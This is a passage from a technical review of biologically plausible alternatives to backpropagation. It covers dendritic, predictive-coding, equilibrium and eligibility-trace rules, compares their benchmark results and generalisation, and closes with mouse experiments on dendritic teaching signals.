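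In *Towards deep learning with segregated dendrites*, Guerguiev, Lillicrap and Richards (2017) proposed that the shape of pyramidal neurons, the main excitatory neurons of the cortex, could help deliver such targets. These neurons receive sensory input mostly near the cell body and feedback from higher areas mostly on distant branches called apical dendrites, so one neuron can keep the two kinds of signal apart. Guerguiev and colleagues thought this more likely than a separate set of neurons for errors, because a little noise in a spiking neuron's firing would flip the sign of an error close to zero and make synapses weaken when they should strengthen.

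Their model learns each image in four steps:

1. The image drives the network without any target. Feedback from the output reaches the apical dendrites through fixed random weights.
2. Each hidden neuron averages its apical voltage over the last 20 to 30 milliseconds. This average sets the size of a plateau potential, a long electrical event in the dendrite.
3. A teaching input makes the correct output neuron fire at its maximum rate and silences the others. Each hidden neuron then produces a second plateau.
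4. The hidden neuron's target is its original firing rate plus the second plateau minus the first. Its input synapses change to bring the rate closer to this target.

If a neuron's plateaus are 0.4 without the target and 0.6 with it, the teaching signal is +0.2. Because the signal is a difference, it can be negative even though both plateaus are positive. As in feedback alignment, the forward weights adapted to the random feedback, and the forward and feedback pathways became approximate inverses during the first pass through the data.

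The model's error rate on MNIST was 8.3% with no hidden layer, 4.1% with one and 3.2% with two, so the early layers learned something useful. More than two hidden layers brought no significant improvement. The model avoids weight transport and separate error neurons, but it needs a teacher for the output neurons and some way to time the plateaus before and after the teaching input. In real neurons, plateaus can trigger bursts of spikes, but in the model they don't affect the neuron's firing.

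### Dendritic target propagation

Galloni and colleagues (*Cell Reports*, 2026) imposed more biological constraints. Each of their two hidden layers had 500 excitatory neurons, 50 inhibitory neurons acting on cell bodies and 50 acting on dendrites. No synapse could change sign, and the teaching signal also changed the neuron's activity.

The main new idea is the inhibition of the dendrites. While the network receives only an image, feedback from the layer above excites each apical dendrite, and local inhibition learns to cancel it. Suppose the excitation is 3 and the inhibition is −3, so the dendrite's state is 0. A teaching signal then pushes the output neurons towards the correct answer. If this raises the activity of a neuron in the layer above by 0.5, and that neuron excites the dendrite through a weight of 2, the excitation rises to 4. The inhibition is still −3, so the dendrite's state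 becomes +1.

The positive dendritic state is the teaching signal for the neuron's other synapses. If the sender's activity is 0.6 and the step size is 0.1, the synapse strengthens by 0.06, as long as the receiving neuron is active. This state also raises the neuron's activity, which passes the signal to the layer below.

Learning depended on how well the inhibition cancelled the feedback. When Galloni and colleagues left the inputs to the dendrite-targeting neurons at their random starting strengths, cancellation and classification were both poor. Training these inputs with a Hebbian rule improved both and brought the excitatory weight changes closer to those of backpropagation. A rule that is too weak to train a whole network may therefore still be useful for training part of it. On a harder test with points arranged in spirals, the full method was about as accurate as backpropagation.

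These results came from networks whose feedback weights matched the forward ones. Fixed random feedback worked less well here than in the original feedback alignment experiments. All the weights between layers were positive, so the forward and feedback weights started only 45 degrees apart, but the angle between them grew as the network learned. Galloni and colleagues then let each feedback synapse detect how much its sender's activity changed when the target arrived and update its weight accordingly. This improved the match without copying any weights.

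The method deals with weight transport, the fixed signs of synapses and feedback that changes activity. It only partly removes the objection about phases. Signals flow up and down all the time, but the simulations still run the network for 15 time steps without a target, then 15 more with one.

### Predictive coding and prospective configuration

In a predictive coding network, each neuron has a local error, which is the difference between its activity and the activity its inputs predict. During learning, the network holds the output at its target while the other neurons settle to values that minimise the sum of the squared errors. The weights change only after the neurons have settled, and each weight changes in proportion to the sender's activity and the receiver's local error.

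In the two-weight chain, the network holds the input at 1 and the output at 2, and the hidden value *h* settles at 0.9, where ½(*h* − 0.5)² + ½(2 − 2*h*)² is lowest. The hidden unit's error is then 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, and the output's error is 2 − 1.8 = 0.2. With a step size of 0.1, *w*₁ rises by 0.04 and *w*₂ by 0.018. Backpropagation raised them by 0.2 and 0.05, so the two rules change the weights in different proportions as well as by different amounts.

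Predictive coding and backpropagation agree more closely if the network has little time to settle. The hidden value starts to move at a rate of 2 × 1, which is the signal it would receive in backpropagation. Several researchers have therefore used predictive coding to approximate backpropagation, either by changing the weights early or by pushing the output only slightly towards its target.

According to the 2024 theory of prospective configuration, full settling is an advantage. The neurons first settle into a pattern of activity that fits the right answer, and the weights then change to make that pattern more likely next time. This can protect knowledge that is already correct.

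Suppose the sight of a river activates a hidden neuron, which predicts both the sound of water and the smell of fish. All three weights are 1, so both predictions are 1. One day an animal with an injured ear smells the fish but hears nothing. The targets are therefore 0 for the sound and 1 for the smell:

| | Prediction of sound | Prediction of smell |
|---|---|---|
| Before learning | 1 | 1 |
| After one step of backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.90 |
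| After one step of prospective configuration | 0.92 | 0.99 |

Backpropagation weakens the connection from the sight to the hidden neuron, which also weakens the correct prediction of smell. In prospective configuration, the hidden neuron first settles from 1 to 0.67. At this level it predicts too little smell, and the resulting positive error strengthens the connection to smell, which offsets most of the damage to that prediction. Prospective configuration also learns less about the sound in this step, but its prediction of smell falls by only about a sixth as much as its prediction of sound, compared with about half for backpropagation.

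Its proponents compared predictive coding networks with ordinary networks trained by backpropagation, and found that prospective configuration learned better in all these settings:

- An image classifier with 15 layers reduced its test error faster, and the advantage grew with depth.
- Networks that changed their weights after every example learned faster and reached a lower error.
- Networks that alternated between two sets of clothing images forgot less of one set while learning the other.
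- Networks adapted better when the meanings of some outputs changed repeatedly during training.
- Networks trained on few examples made fewer errors.
- Convolutional networks did better on CIFAR-10.
- Networks that learned to predict rewards collected more reward on three standard control tasks.

These comparisons used the best step size for each rule, so the results aren't just due to a bad setting for backpropagation. Several of the tests measured the average error during training, which reflects the speed of learning as well as the final result. Prospective configuration is slow on ordinary computers because the network's activity must go through many rounds of settling for every weight change. Other researchers have sped it up by changing the weights while the activity is still settling.

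Prospective configuration removes the objection about local errors and allows feedback to change activity. Standard predictive coding still needs matching forward and feedback weights, as well as neurons or dendrites that represent errors separately from activity. If the weights start equal, they stay equal because both receive the same changes. With some decay, they can also become equal over time even if they start different.

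### Equilibrium propagation

A network can avoid separate error signals by comparing its activity in two states. Scellier and Bengio (2016), in *Equilibrium Propagation*, showed how such a comparison can give the gradient of a well-defined loss. The network has connections in both directions and learns in three steps:

1. It holds the input fixed and lets the activity settle.
2. It pushes the outputs slightly towards their targets, with strength β, and lets the activity settle again.
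3. For each connection, it multiplies the activities of the two neurons in each state. The weight change is proportional to the product after the push minus the product before it, divided by β.

In a chain with an input of 1, a first weight of 1, a second weight of 0.5 and a target of 1, the second connection works in both directions, so the hidden value is 1 + 0.5*y* and the output *y* is half the hidden value. The hidden and output values settle at 1.333 and 0.667, and their product is 0.889. Pushing the output towards the target with β = 0.1 moves them to 1.353 and 0.706, and the product becomes 0.955. The rule therefore gives (0.955 − 0.889)/0.1, or about 0.66, for the second weight. With β = 0.01 it gives 0.73, and the exact gradient is 0.74.

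The push spreads through the same connections that produced the answer, so the network needs no special circuit for errors. Scellier and Bengio trained networks with up to three hidden layers on MNIST in this way. In *Updates of Equilibrium Prop Match Gradients of Backprop Through Time* (2019), Ernoult, Grollier and colleagues proved that, in a version that runs in discrete time steps, the changes in activity after the push match, step by step, the gradients that backpropagation would compute by going backwards through the settling process.

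But this equivalence holds only when the input stays the same while the network settles. *A deel learning theory for neural networks grounded in physics* (2021) calls this a "very specific setting". The match therefore doesn't show how a brain could learn from speech, which changes over time. Equilibrium propagation also still has the weight transport problem, since each pair of neurons must have equally strong connections in both directions, and it still faces the objection about phases.

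### O'Reilly's temporal derivative theory

In *This is how the Neocortex Learns* (June 2026), O'Reilly argued that the brain naturally provides the two states, because the cortex first predicts what will happen and then the outcome arrives. The change in each neuron's activity between the two is its teaching signal. Connections in both directions spread the effect of the outcome through the network, so hidden neurons get their own signals too.

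O'Reilly assigns a central role to the pulvinar, a part of the thalamus that exchanges signals with much of the visual cortex. Many ordinary connections from higher cortical areas create a prediction there. A few very strong connections from lower areas then impose the actual outcome. The neurons that supply the outcome fire in bursts every 100 to 200 milliseconds and are otherwise silent, so the pulvinar alternates between prediction and outcome. It sends both states back to the cortex, one after the other, without calculating the difference itself.

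A synapse could detect the difference by comparing a fast average of recent activity with a slow one. Suppose activity has long been at 25 spikes per second and then rises to 50. After 100 milliseconds, an average with a time constant of 20 milliseconds has reached almost 50, while one with a time constant of 100 milliseconds has reached about 41. The fast average minus the slow one is +9, so the synapse strengthens. A fall from 50 to 25 gives −9, and constant activity gives zero at any level. O'Reilly proposes that two competing enzymes inside the synapse provide the averages, and cites plasticity experiments by Jang and colleagues that agree with the predicted pattern.

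Like self-supervised training, this theory needs no teacher. It also avoids negative firing rates and separate error neurons, and known brain rhythms set the timing of the outcome.

O'Reilly also makes the much stronger claim that "there is only one framework" that meets all three criteria for a theory of cortical learning. Such a theory should approximate an algorithm that can scale to human-level intelligence, fit known brain circuits and explain the chemistry of the synapse. O'Reilly rejects Hebbian learning because nothing suggests that it can train deep networks. Predictive coding fails in O'Reilly's view because it needs separate channels for predictions, outcomes and errors, and there is no significant evidence that the cortex has them.

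The main problem with this claim is that it holds rival theories to a higher standard. The evidence for scaling comes from large language models trained by exact backpropagation. O'Reilly's spiking networks have learned a range of cognitive tasks, but this doesn't show that their approximation of backpropagation would scale in the same way. If resembling backpropagation is enough to meet the first criterion, several other theories meet it too. O'Reilly also states that the chemical account depends on one enzyme responding faster than the other.

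The circuits are also compatible with more than one theory. *‘Backpropagation and the brain’ realized in cortical error neuron microcircuits* describes a model with dedicated error neurons that learns continuously and lets feedback change activity. Whittington and Bogacz had already argued that more than one such model could be right, since different brain circuits may use different ones. Comparing activity over time suits the prediction of the next sensory input, because an outcome always arrives, while explicit error neurons suit tasks in which the time of the outcome is uncertain. O'Reilly's theory therefore seems a strong candidate for sensory prediction, but the case against all the others is unconvincing.

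### Rules for sequences

A network can carry information forwards instead of storing a sequence and going through it backwards. Real-time recurrent learning, an older method, does this by continuously tracking how every weight has affected every neuron. A fully connected network of 100 neurons has 10,000 weights, so the method has to keep a million numbers up to date. Most of them describe a synapse's effect on distant neurons, and that information would not be available at the synapse.

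In 2020, Bellec and colleagues introduced e-prop, a less demanding rule that tracks only each synapse's direct effect on its own receiving neuron, in a record called an eligibility trace. The same network then needs about 10,000 running numbers. For a simple neuron that retains 90% of its activity from one step to the next, each step also multiplies the trace by 0.9, then adds the sending neuron's current activity. A single input of 1 leaves a trace of 1, then 0.9, then 0.81, and about 0.35 after ten steps.

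When an error occurs at the output, feedback connections send each neuron its own teaching signal. The synapse then changes by

step size × teaching signal × eligibility trace

and adds up these changes over time. If the signal is +2 after ten steps and the step size is 0.1, the weight rises by about 0.07. The synapse can therefore get credit for an earlier input without storing the whole sequence. The feedback weights can be random, as in feedback alignment.

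E-prop removes the objection about stored activity, but it misses some of a synapse's indirect effects on the error. Suppose neuron A activates neuron B, and B causes an error much later, when A's activity has died away. The exact gradient gives A's input synapses some of the credit, but their traces have faded, so e-prop gives them almost none. E-prop therefore approximates the gradient well only when these indirect effects are small. It also still needs a target and a separate signal for each neuron.

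*Backpropagation through space, time and the brain* (Ellenberger, Haider and colleagues, 2024; published in *Nature Communications* in 2026) presents a theory called generalised latent equilibrium, in which neurons estimate future errors from present ones.

A neuron's membrane smooths its input, so the neuron responds with a delay. But its firing can also depend on how fast its voltage is changing, which partly makes up for the delay. If the voltage is 3 and rises by 0.2 per millisecond, a neuron with a look-ahead time of 10 milliseconds fires as if the voltage were already 5. Neurons with different delays and look-ahead times let a network combine information from several moments.

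A slow neuron's current activity affects the output only after a delay, so the error needed to train it is not yet available. Ellenberger and colleagues give each neuron a partner that carries its error and estimates the future error by extrapolating the current trend. The synapse then multiplies this estimate by the sending neuron's present activity. This method needs no stored sequence or separate learning phase.

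For a signal that rises and falls smoothly, the estimated error has the same timing and sign as the exact error, but it is too large when the signal changes quickly. If a neuron smooths its input but doesn't look ahead, the estimate is twice the exact error when one cycle lasts about six times the neuron's time constant, and ten times the exact error when a cycle lasts about twice the time constant. These fast errors tend to average out if the weights change slowly.

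In a test with a chain of two slow neurons, this rule learned both the weights and the time constants. Backpropagation with instantaneous errors failed because the errors arrived at the wrong time. Backpropagation through time succeeded only when it stored a long enough stretch of activity. On one-second recordings of spoken commands, the rule reached 91.4% accuracy, compared with 94.9% for the best conventional network, which had to process the whole recording before each update.

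The method works best when the feedback weights match the forward ones, but angles of up to about 30 degrees between them hardly reduced accuracy. EBRAINS's *From brains to AI* describes earlier work by the same group in which synapses used random neural noise to learn such a match. The model's error neurons and their predictions of future errors are still hypotheses, and the team is now looking for signs of the model in brain data. A follow-up paper, *A Variational Latent Equilibrium for Learning in Neuronal Circuits* (Brandt, Haider and colleagues, 2026), derives the exact continuous-time gradient from a similar principle and then modifies it to use only local signals, which makes it clearer which approximations the biological version requires.

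### Which rules follow the gradient

Whether a rule approximates the gradient often depends on its settings as well as its name:

| Rule | Relation to the gradient |
|---|---|
| Feedback alignment | Often unrelated at first, and closer once the forward weights align |
| Target propagation | Generally different, because it inverts the forward weights |
| Dendritic target propagation | Close if inhibition cancels the expected feedback and the feedback weights match |
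| Predictive coding with a weak push or brief settling | Close |
| Prospective configuration | Different, because activity settles fully before the weights change |
| Equilibrium propagation | Exact in the limit of a very weak push, for a constant input |
| Temporal derivative theory | Approximate, if connections in both directions match well enough |
| e-prop | Approximate, because it leaves out indirect effects over time |
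| Generalised latent equilibrium | Approximate, with correct timing but exaggerated fast errors |

A rule can learn well without following the gradient closely. Galloni and colleagues tried several ways of turning the same dendritic teaching signals into weight changes. One rule was based on behavioural timescale synaptic plasticity, a form of learning seen in the hippocampus. In this form of learning, a single dendritic event can change synapses that were active seconds earlier. The rule sometimes changed weights in the opposite direction to backpropagation, yet it classified digits about as well as the rule designed to follow the gradient. A Hebbian rule that ignored the dendritic signals changed weights almost at right angles to the gradient and was less accurate.

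## How well networks trained with brain-like rules perform and generalise

Changing only the learning rule can change how well a network generalises, but few experiments have tested this directly. Most comparisons report only test accuracy, which can be low for different reasons. Suppose two networks each get 70% of the test images right. If the first got 72% of its training images right, its main problem is that the rule could not fit the data, whereas if the second got 100%, its rule fitted the data but found a solution that generalises badly. Another rule might do well on both measures but need too much computing to be used on large problems.

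### Tests on ImageNet

In 2018 Bartunov and colleagues tested whether biologically motivated learning rules still work on hard problems. Al Mubasher and Awad report that the rules did well on MNIST and CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, feedback alignment reached only about a quarter of backpropagation's accuracy, and target propagation failed. *Diffusing Blame* (2026) cites the work as evidence that such rules generally perform poorly beyond simple benchmarks.

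Some later rules have nearly closed this gap. Weight Mirror, product feedback alignment and the Kolen–Pollack method all bring the feedback into line with the forward weights, the last of them through the equal changes and slight decay described earlier. Al Mubasher and Awad collected their ImageNet results:

| Rule | Network | Accuracy | Accuracy with backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight Mirror | ResNet-50 | 76.6% | 77.1% |
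| Kolen–Pollack | ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 77.1% |
| Product feedback alignment (better version) | ResNet-18 | 69.3% | 69.7% |

The poor results of 2018 therefore don't show that exact weight transport is necessary on hard problems. But all three rules still send detailed errors backwards through the network, so they avoid only some of the biological objections. Rules that don't do this are much further behind backpropagation. The best ImageNet accuracy for the Forward-Forward method, which gives each layer its own local objective, is 26.2%, compared with 76.2% for a standard ResNet-50 trained by backpropagation.

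In *Nonlinear Direct Feedback Alignment for Scalable Backpropagation-Free Training*, Lin, Fan and colleagues (2026) tried to improve a rule that sends the output error straight to every part of the network through fixed random weights. They replaced each set of random weights with a small network that learns to predict the right answer from the hidden activity at that point. The derivative of this small network converts the output error into a teaching signal. On ImageNet, this raised the accuracy of a ResNet-32 from 44.2% to 61.3% and that of a small vision transformer from 0.7% to 66.3%. Backpropagation reached 69.2% and 73.6%, respectively.

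With 1,000 classes, an accuracy of 0.7% is barely better than guessing, and Lin and colleagues say that the original rule failed to train the transformer effectively. The rule therefore seems to have failed to fit the training data. It is harder to tell whether the remaining gaps of seven or eight percentage points come from poor fitting or poor generalisation, because the comparison gives only test accuracy.

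The new method is also less biological than its name suggests. Lin and colleagues divided each ImageNet network into three modules and used ordinary backpropagation inside each one. The small networks that produce the teaching signals use their own weights in reverse, so they too involve a little weight transport. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-32's accuracy fell from 85.4% with four modules to 81.5% with 16, while backpropagation reached 92.2%.

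### Smaller images and text

*Biologically Plausible Learning via Bidirectional Spike-Based Distillation* (2025) compares more kinds of learning rule, using the same architecture for every rule within a task. Its own method, BSD, trains one spiking network to turn images into labels and another to turn labels back into images. Each layer learns to make the signals from the two networks agree. The table shows test accuracy for convolutional networks on images (SVHN contains photographs of house numbers) and for recurrent networks that predict the next character in the Harry Potter books.

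| Rule | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Next character |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation, ordinary units | 99.6% | 92.7% | 94.4% | 87.1% | 57.8% | 51.9% |
| Backpropagation, spiking units | 99.3% | 92.5% | 94.1% | 87.0% | 57.2% | 27.8% |
| Predictive coding | 99.4% | 92.0% | 94.5% | 72.9% | 53.1% | 38.8% |
| Counter-current learning | 96.3% | 83.7% | 88.8% | 82.9% | 56.3% | – |
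| Dendritic localised learning | 98.9% | 90.9% | 85.8% | 70.9% | 38.6% | 33.7% |
| Spike timing gated by reward | 91.7% | 74.3% | 50.0% | 33.2% | 1.5% | – |
| BSD | 99.4% | 91.1% | 90.8% | 84.1% | 53.5% | 41.8% |

The paper calls BSD's performance comparable to backpropagation's, which is fair for MNIST. The two also had similar errors on three forecasting tasks, such as predicting electricity use. But BSD is 3.6 points behind on SVHN, which means 63% more errors, and ten points behind on text. Most of the differences between the seven rules don't show up on MNIST, where five of them score above 98%.

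The choice of baseline also matters. BSD does much worse on text than backpropagation with ordinary units, but much better than backpropagation with spiking units. Spiking units barely worsen backpropagation's results on the images, so its poor result with them on text may be partly due to poor settings. Predictive coding is 14 points behind on CIFAR-10 here, but Al Mubasher and Awad cite work in which it matches backpropagation on small convolutional networks. The result of a single comparison can therefore depend as much on the implementation as on the rule.

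BSD meets the paper's five criteria for biological plausibility, which include separate forward and feedback weights, spiking neurons and no separate learning phases. But its local objective compares a whole layer's activity for one image with its activity for other images in the same batch. It isn't clear how a single synapse would get that information.

Predicting characters is also a much smaller task than training a modern language model. Al Mubasher and Awad found no result for predictive coding or dendritic localised learning at the scale of GPT models, and no recurrent network trained with e-prop that matches a mainstream transformer on language. They conclude that no alternative yet combines backpropagation's accuracy at scale, range of tasks and fit with existing hardware. They would change this conclusion if a strictly local rule matched backpropagation on the full ImageNet dataset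 or on a GPT-class language model, using a similar amount of computation. They don't count a rule as strictly local if it sends errors back through the network, even through random weights.

### Learning under Dale's constraint

The results so far come mostly from networks that do not follow Dale's principle, which holds that each neuron either excites all its targets or inhibits all of them. Earlier work imposed this constraint on the forward network but usually still trained it by backpropagation. Abel and Ullman (2026), in *Learning in Deep Networks under Dale's Constraint*, imposed it on the learning signals as well.

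They represent each quantity that can be positive or negative by two groups of neurons whose activity is never negative. For example, a teaching signal of −3 could be an activity of 2 in a group that strengthens synapses and 5 in a group that weakens them. If the sending neuron's activity is 0.5 and the step size is 0.1, the first group strengthens the synapse by 0.1 and the second weakens it by 0.25. The net change is −0.15, the same as for a single signal of −3. Abel and Ullman proved that this method gives exactly the same updates as backpropagation when the network uses ReLU units and its feedback weights match its forward weights.

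They then tested fully connected networks built from these paired units. The figures are test accuracies:

| Units and training | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary units, twice the width, backpropagation | 97.8% | 88.1% | 55.5% |
| Paired units, backpropagation | 97.8% | 88.1% | 56.4% |
| Paired units, local rule, matching weights | 97.8% | 88.1% | 56.5% |
| Paired units, local rule, mismatched weights | 95.2% | 79.5% | 41.7% |

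Starting with slightly mismatched forward and feedback weights did almost no harm, but networks did much worse when the two sets of weights started nearly at right angles to each other. The rule changes corresponding forward and feedback weights by the same amount, so any initial difference between them remains.

On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, the constrained network reached 42.3% accuracy, compared with 37.1% for an ordinary convolutional network trained by backpropagation with the same number of units. The gain must come from the architecture rather than the learning rule, because the weights matched in this experiment and so, by Abel and Ullman's theorem, backpropagation would have made the same updates to the paired units.

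### Worse generalisation in recurrent networks

Liu, Ghosh and colleagues, in *Beyond accuracy* (2022), tested the effect of the learning rule on generalisation more directly. They trained recurrent networks while keeping the architecture, data and loss the same, and compared four ways of changing the recurrent weights:

- backpropagation through time, which gives the exact gradient
- e-prop with feedback weights that match the output weights
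- RFLO, a similar rule with random feedback weights
- MDGL, which adds local chemical signals between cells

The three biologically plausible rules leave out parts of the gradient that a synapse could not calculate. Liu and colleagues used three tasks: recognising a digit presented as a sequence, producing a given pattern over time, and deciding whether two stimuli separated by a delay match. For each run they measured the generalisation gap, which is training accuracy minus test accuracy.

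On all three tasks, the biologically plausible rules had larger generalisation gaps on average. Failure to fit the data cannot be the main explanation, because all the rules reached mostly similar training accuracy. The biologically plausible rules' gaps also varied more between random starting weights, so a single run could be misleading.

These rules also led to sharper minima, and runs with sharper minima tended to have larger generalisation gaps. The correlation held among runs that used the same rule, and Liu and colleagues also checked measures of sharpness that do not depend on the scale of the weights. But the correlation was loose, and they suggest that other factors also affect the gap.

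### The curvature theorem

Liu and colleagues explain the sharper minima by splitting each approximate gradient into two parts:

approximate gradient = ρ × exact gradient + **e**

The vector **e** is at right angles to the exact gradient, and ρ measures how far the rule moves along the gradient compared with backpropagation at the same step size. In the experiments, ρ was between about 0.02 and 0.3.

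Step size limits how sharp a minimum gradient descent can settle at, so a rule that takes shorter steps along the gradient can settle at sharper minima. Suppose the step size is 0.1, the curvature in one direction is 50 and the weight is 1 away from the minimum. An exact gradient step multiplies this distance by 1 − 0.1 × 50 = −4, so the weight ends up 4 away on the other side. With ρ = 0.1 and no component of **e** in this direction, the factor is 1 − 0.1 × 0.1 × 50 = 0.5, so the distance halves with each step and the weight settles.

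Under the theorem, training can settle only where the curvature is at most 1/η for backpropagation and 1/(|ρ|η) for the approximate rule, where η is the step size. The usual stability argument gives limits twice as high, but their ratio is the same. For the measured values of ρ, the limit for the approximate rules is about 3 to 50 times the limit for backpropagation.

The proof assumes a network with one output, a squared error measured only at the last time step, and training on a single example until the error is zero. It also gives only an upper limit on sharpness, so a rule with a small ρ can settle at a sharp minimum but doesn't have to. This fits the greater variation between runs.

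Liu and colleagues tested the explanation by multiplying the exact gradient by ρ, so that backpropagation moved as far along the gradient as an e-prop network did. Backpropagation then reached similarly sharp minima and also generalised worse. The same problem therefore appeared without any biological approximation, which suggests that the biologically plausible rules generalised worse largely because their steps along the gradient were too short. Wang and Roberts's finding that larger steps improved image classifiers is consistent with this.

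Using a larger step size to make up for a small ρ also enlarges **e**. Suppose the exact gradient has length 1, ρ is 0.1 and **e** has length 0.5. To move as far along the gradient as backpropagation, the rule needs a step size ten times larger. The sideways part then has length 5, and the whole step is about five times as long as backpropagation's. When Liu and colleagues scaled up the e-prop rule's steps like this, the numbers in the network soon overflowed.

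Liu and colleagues suggest several remedies. A rule could follow the gradient more closely, or start with large steps to avoid sharp minima and then reduce them to keep training stable. Preliminary experiments supported the second idea. They speculate that serotonin neurons, which seem to help adjust the speed of learning when outcomes are uncertain, could control such a schedule in the brain. Noise could also help, but only if it pushes the weights in the right directions. The sideways errors in their experiments did not seem to help the networks find flatter minima.

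The explanation is weakest where it links sharpness to generalisation, a relationship that *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) still calls "subtle". Step size may also have affected generalisation in other ways. The evidence that these rules generalised worse is therefore stronger than the evidence that sharpness was the reason.

### Later and contrary results

Other studies have mixed results, but they use different rules and tasks, so they do not directly replicate Liu and colleagues' work. *Meta-Learning Biologically Plausible Plasticity Rules with Random Feedback Pathways* (2022) finds that feedback alignment has poor accuracy in deeper networks and performs worse than backpropagation when data is limited. In contrast, prospective configuration made fewer errors than backpropagation when training examples were few.

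Inoue, Röhrbein and Knoblauch (2026), in *Guiding Sparse Neural Networks with Neurobiological Principles to Elicit Biologically Plausible Representations*, also report better generalisation than backpropagation from few examples. Their hidden layers use a Hebbian rule, and the output layer combines a Hebbian rule with random weight changes, which it reinforces if they reduce the error. They tested fully connected networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10. In the standard comparison with one hidden layer, their rule was slightly less accurate than backpropagation.

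These two findings are compatible. The hidden layers learn without using the labels, so they can't adapt to memorise the labels. This could reduce overfitting when labels are scarce but hurt performance when there are many. This explanation doesn't contradict the findings of Liu and colleagues, because their rules all send label errors to the hidden neurons.

It is also not known whether Liu and colleagues' result holds in deeper recurrent networks. *Generalizing E-prop to Deep Networks* (Millidge, 2025) makes such a test possible by extending e-prop to assign credit across layers as well as across time.

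### Cost, hardware and tuning

Some rules are accurate but require a lot of computation. Al Mubasher and Awad cite a version of predictive coding that matches backpropagation on SVHN and CIFAR but needs about 100 times as much computation. Equilibrium propagation comes within about 0.6 percentage points of backpropagation through time on CIFAR-10, but the network has to settle repeatedly for every update.

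*Traces Propagation* (2025) points out that rules with eligibility traces still need a lot of memory, even though they avoid storing past activity. A fully connected recurrent network of 1,000 neurons has a million connections, and so needs about a million traces for each sequence it processes. For a sequence of 300 steps, backpropagation through time would store only 300,000 activity values.

The computing time and memory these rules need matter to engineers but are weak evidence against a theory of the brain, because a physical network settles without a computer simulating each round, and each synapse could hold its own trace.

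Backpropagation also benefits from what Sara Hooker called the hardware lottery, in which an idea succeeds partly because it suits the available hardware. Today's AI chips efficiently multiply large matrices for many examples at once, which is most of what backpropagation requires. Sparse spikes and separate updates at each synapse use these chips less efficiently. Brain-inspired chips such as Intel's Loihi suit them better, but researchers still usually train large spiking networks on conventional chips, using backpropagation with surrogate gradients. Even with better hardware, they have not yet found a local rule that can train such networks well.

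Hardware can explain why a rule is slow, but it affects a fully trained network's accuracy only indirectly, since a faster chip would carry out the same updates. If each experiment takes 100 times as long, researchers can try far fewer settings and have to use smaller networks, which can increase errors.

Giving every rule the same architecture doesn't make a comparison neutral, because engineers have spent decades choosing architectures, starting weights and optimisers that work well with backpropagation. In Lin and colleagues' experiments, the original random-feedback rule reached 44.2% on ImageNet with a ResNet-32 but only 0.7% with a transformer, while backpropagation did better with the transformer than with the ResNet. How badly the rule appears to fail therefore depends on which architecture is tested.

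Learning rules are sometimes compared using different optimisers. *Supervised Training Rapidly Degrades Early Visual Cortex Alignment* (2026) uses the same convolutional architecture for every rule, but it trains the backpropagation network using Adam, a gradually falling step size and two regularisers, and the feedback alignment network using SGD with momentum, starting at half the step size. A difference between these networks therefore can't be attributed to the feedback weights alone.

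Tuning probably explains only part of backpropagation's lead. Weight Mirror and product feedback alignment nearly match backpropagation on architectures that engineers developed for backpropagation, so those architectures don't greatly hinder a rule that follows the gradient closely. Lin and colleagues searched for the best step size for each method, yet their rule's accuracy fell as they divided the network more finely. This suggests that the quality of the teaching signals limits the rule's accuracy.

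### What a fair comparison would hold constant

A fair test of generalisation would use the same data, loss, architecture and starting weights for each rule, and compare networks at the same training loss. Otherwise, a rule may seem to generalise differently only because its network has learned less. The test would report training and test accuracy over many random starts, since Liu and colleagues found that the variation between runs also depends on the rule.

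Researchers should also tune each rule equally. If they try 50 combinations of step size and other settings for backpropagation, they should try 50 for its rival, and choose the best combination for each using images outside the final test set. They should repeat the comparison on an architecture developed for the rival rule, training it with both rules. Otherwise, an improvement like Abel and Ullman's on Tiny ImageNet could easily be credited to the rival rule when it came from the architecture.

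Two further controls would help to explain any difference that remains. A network with only its output layer trained would show how much the brain-like rule had improved the hidden layers. Backpropagation with shortened steps, as in Liu and colleagues' experiment, would show whether the brain-like rule's solutions differ because of the direction of its updates or only because it moves more slowly along the gradient. Studies should report computing time and memory separately from generalisation, because a rule that needs a lot of either on today's chips may still find solutions that generalise well.

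## What brain recordings show about error signals

The comparisons so far tested learning rules in simulations. Finding out whether a brain uses any of them is harder, because a recording shows how a neuron's activity changes but not how it should change. Valerio Francioni, a neuroscientist quoted by MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences, gives the example of recording someone's brain during piano lessons. The recording would show changes that accompany learning, but nobody could tell which neurons needed to become more active to improve the playing.

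### Opposite signals in the dendrites of mouse neurons

Francioni, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Vectorized instructive signals in cortical dendrites during a brain-computer interface task*, avoided this problem by deciding what each neuron should do. They connected a few neurons in a mouse's cortex to a screen so that their activity directly controlled the picture. *Nature* published the study in February 2026.

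In each of six mice, the team chose eight or ten pyramidal neurons and divided them at random into two equal groups. A striped pattern on the screen turned towards horizontal when the first group became more active, and towards vertical when the second group did. If the stripes reached horizontal within 28 seconds, the mouse got a drop of sugar water. The team set the target so that a mouse would succeed about half the time by chance. Accuracy averaged 63% over the first eight days and 80% over the next six. The first group stayed about as active as before, while the second became less active.

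A signal broadcast to all neurons would be the same for both groups. A vectorised instructive signal, which is tailored to each neuron, should be opposite for the two groups, because they had opposite effects on the stripes.

The team looked for such a signal in the apical dendrites, where much of the feedback from other areas arrives. Activity there usually rises and falls with activity near the cell body, so they measured how far each dendritic event differed from what the cell body would predict. For example, if a neuron's dendritic events are usually twice as large as those near its cell body, an event of 3 near the cell body predicts a dendritic event of 6. A dendritic event of 7 then gives a difference of +1, and one of 5 gives −1. These were the average differences, in standardised units:

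| Neurons | While the stripes approached the target | While they moved away |
|---|---|---|
| First group (turned the stripes towards the target) | 0.005 | −0.10 |
| Second group (turned them away) | −0.14 | 0.05 |

The dendritic signals were therefore stronger in the first group when the error was falling, and in the second group when it was rising. The effects were small and appeared only in averages over hundreds of neurons, but all six mice showed the pattern. It also held among neurons whose cell bodies were equally active in both periods, so differences in firing can't easily explain it.

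In other mice, the team used light to activate inhibitory neurons that act on the apical dendrites. The opposite signals disappeared, and the mice failed to learn. Their accuracy in the later sessions was 56%, not reliably better than chance. This shows that the light disrupted something needed for learning, but it may have disrupted more than the teaching signal. The light also cut the rate of events near the cell bodies by about four-fifths. The team adjusted the target to suit this lower activity, so the task was still possible, but such a large change could harm learning in several ways.

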